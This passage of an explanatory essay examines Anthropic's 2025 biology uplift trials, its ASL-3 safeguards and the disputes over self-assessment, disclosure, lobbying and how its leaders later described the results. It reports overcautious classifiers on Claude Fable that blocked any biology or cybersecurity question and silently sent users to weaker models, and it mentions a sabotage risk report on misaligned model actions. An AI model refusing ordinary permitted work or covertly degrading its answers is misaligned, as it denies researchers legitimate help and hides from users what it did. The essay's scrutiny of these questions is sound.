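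He also doubted that test results affected companies' decisions much. Claude Opus 4 is at least a partial counterexample, since Anthropic applied costly safeguards after test results it could have interpreted as less worrying. But the safeguards were ready by then. The policy would have faced a harder test if a worrying result had forced Anthropic to delay a release.

Anthropic argued that its policy made such delays less likely by giving it a commercial reason to finish its safeguards early. According to Perrigo, the only outside penalty for breaking the policy was possible damage to the company's reputation. The same commercial pressure could therefore lead Anthropic to change the policy.

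Nine days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was not sure, because the exception could plausibly cover many employees. Mowshowitz sided with Greenblatt and thought that even if the change was harmless, its timing made it look as though Anthropic could not meet the old standard by the release.

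That dispute is relevant to the objection to self-assessment, although it did not concern the uplift trial. Anthropic chose the test, the level of uplift that called for more protection, and what that protection had to achieve. An independent grader such as Deloitte could check only the test.

One reply to these complaints is that full disclosure would be dangerous because a detailed rubric could help an attacker. Ho and Berg accepted that developers face a trade-off, and said the right amount of disclosure depends on whether the tests are meant to inform the public, the company or policymakers.

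Governments also saw more than the public did. Mowshowitz, drawing on the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, reported that the British and American government AI institutes had helped with the tests and received capability reports with minimal redactions. He thought their help was especially valuable where important information is classified, and that such arrangements should no longer be optional.

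This is a strong answer to the charge of secrecy, because people outside Anthropic could examine evidence too sensitive to publish. It is a weaker answer to the charge of self-assessment, because Anthropic still made the decision and the public still had only the company's account of the trial. Ho and Berg would have trusted tests by outside organisations more, though they noted that these were less frequent, sometimes did not name the models, and might not happen before a release.

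Later that year, Anthropic tried a more open arrangement for a different danger. It asked METR for an external review of its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic published the review with the report, redacting some text. It could do the same for an uplift trial by letting a reviewer read the rubric and the individual plans, then publishing the reviewer's opinion of the result.

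Criticism of Anthropic also has to be weighed against what its competitors published. Ho and Berg counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Four of the eight developers they examined had published nothing about such tests. David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared Anthropic, which is open about its models' faults, to the only car company that publishes how many people its cars kill. That company would look the least safe but would have the clearest incentive to improve.

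Criticism of the process continued with newer models in 2026. In the middle of that year, the Future of Life Institute still found no outside verification of developers' dangerous-capability tests. In his 2026 review, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Mowshowitz again agreed with a release under ASL-3, but wrote that "the process Anthropic uses is breaking down". He did not expect the process to give a reliable answer for Claude Opus 5.

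By then, the argument had also moved from the models to their safeguards. In a later 2025 post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all accepted that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. A company that accepts this has to prove that its safeguards work, rather than that its model is harmless, and outsiders have the same reasons not to rely on its word alone.

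### Whether the warnings served Anthropic's interests

While Ho and Berg worried that developers would understate danger, David Sacks, the White House AI and cryptocurrency czar, accused Anthropic of exaggerating it. In October 2025, he wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means shaping the rules to suit oneself at the expense of competitors. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held Anthropic principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

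Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature" that had proved powerful and unpredictable. The dispute was therefore about Anthropic's general warnings and its support for regulation, and neither man mentioned the uplift trials in the reported exchange.

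A week later, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". He also agreed with Vice President JD Vance about making the most of AI in areas such as medicine. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had also defended Anthropic.

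Amodei answered more specifically in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the laws Anthropic had supported in California and New York mainly required transparency, and that the company had pushed to exempt smaller firms unlikely to build frontier models. Rules that exempt small firms are a poor way to keep them out of the market, but such rules could still burden larger competitors. Amodei also thought the time for targeted legislation on bioweapons might be approaching.

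Sacks was not persuaded. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported in August that he was still accusing Anthropic of wanting strict rules that only it can easily follow and that would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models.

The published trial results do not fit well with the idea that Anthropic was exaggerating the risk. It reported that every plan contained a critical failure, cleared one of its two new models, and set an upper threshold that even a score of 100% could not reach. But it also removed the model's safeguards and gave credit for partly correct plans, both of which can make uplift look larger. There were good reasons for both choices. Readers who suspect Anthropic of either exaggerating or downplaying the risk can find some evidence for their view, and no one can judge whether 2.53× was a fair result without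 the rubric and individual scores.

Some critics suspected marketing rather than lobbying. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Jan Leike, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that his favourite thing about it was that it was "so strong that we had to turn on additional safety mitigations". Mowshowitz objected to the phrasing but thought it revealed something true of every developer, which is that a worrying result on a test for dangerous capabilities also advertises how capable the model is. A 2026 forum post, *Against credulous AI hype*, was harsher, suggesting that Anthropic had published its claims about a later, unreleased model to build hype before its stock-market listing.

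Mowshowitz guessed that the safeguards added about 1% to Anthropic's computing costs, and a commenter on *Claude 4 You* estimated 4%, or possibly 10%. Amodei later said the classifiers made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Anthropic was willing to pay for its precautions, but it may also have had a commercial motive. Amodei worried that competitors could save money by dropping their classifiers, so Anthropic has a business reason as well as a safety reason to want every developer to use them.

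### Whether the safeguards got in biologists' way

The burden on legitimate users seems to have been small in 2025. Mowshowitz asked his readers for examples of harmless requests that Claude Opus 4's classifiers had blocked, and received only a few. One was a joke about a drug laboratory. Another came from someone reading scientific documents, which he considered a potentially real problem. He expected that most people would never notice the classifiers unless they worked in certain areas of advanced biology, or perhaps chemistry or nuclear physics.

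An informal request on social media is weak evidence, because professional biologists may not have seen it. Still, the small number of complaints fits Anthropic's decision to block only the worst misuses.

Complaints became much more serious in 2026. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had released Claude Fable with safeguards so sensitive that they blocked any question about biology or cybersecurity. At first, Anthropic also sent such questions to less capable models without telling the user. It reversed that decision after many people objected.

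The 2025 trials cannot show whether restrictions like these are worthwhile, because they measured only how much a model might help someone with bad intentions. Nobody measured how much work honest researchers would lose, which matters more as the blocking becomes broader.

### How Anthropic's leaders later described the results

Anthropic's descriptions of the evidence became bolder over time. In September 2025, Anthropic still called ASL-3 a precautionary decision.

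Four months later, Amodei wrote that measurements from mid-2025 showed models might already be providing substantial uplift in several areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He said this led Anthropic to decide that Claude Opus 4 and several later models "needed" ASL-3. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a warning to the world and quoted Amodei's view that there was "a serious risk of a major attack" over a few years. *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), by a University of Virginia writer on AI and biology, welcomed the essay for forcing readers to be honest about dangerous edge cases.

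The published trials only partly support Amodei's summary, because "doubling or tripling" describes the best result but not the typical one. On the updated rubric, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 were 1.53× and 1.70×.

The trials measured scores, while Amodei wrote about the likelihood of success. Nobody in either group wrote a workable plan, so the trials could not show a doubling in the success rate. Like Kaplan in May 2025, he may have been relying on Anthropic's unpublished threat analysis, which outsiders cannot check.

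The chance of success is only one part of the risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into six parameters, including the number of people with the resources and intent to attack, the technical and operational success rates, the chance of an epidemic, and the number of deaths. If an AI model doubled the technical success rate and changed nothing else, the expected number of deaths would also double. A written trial provides some evidence about success rates, but none about how many people would attempt an attack.

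Amodei discussed that missing part at length, with arguments that may be sound but do not come from the trials. He argued that people able to carry out a biological attack rarely want to, because they tend to be highly educated and disciplined, with a lot to lose. An AI model, he said, could give a trained scientist's ability to someone who has the motive but not the skill. He thought the best objection was that such people might still lack the patience or interest, but considered this "very flimsy protection".

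Amodei also presented a precaution as something closer to a finding. In May 2025, Anthropic said it did not know whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Eight months later, Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the model had needed the protections. His list also included Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic had published no human uplift trials.

He was more cautious about the whole process of producing a weapon, writing that models were "likely now approaching" the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a scientific degree outside biology complete it. He compared this help to technical support, with a model guiding someone through problems over weeks or months. The laboratory trial with 153 novices came much closer to testing that kind of help than a two-day planning exercise does, and its estimate for a typical task is consistent with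 a doubling but not a tripling.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous research. This statement reportedly concerned skilled users, so it does not strictly conflict with Amodei's essay. But someone who read only the statement would get a very different idea of what the 2025 tests had found than someone who read only the essay.
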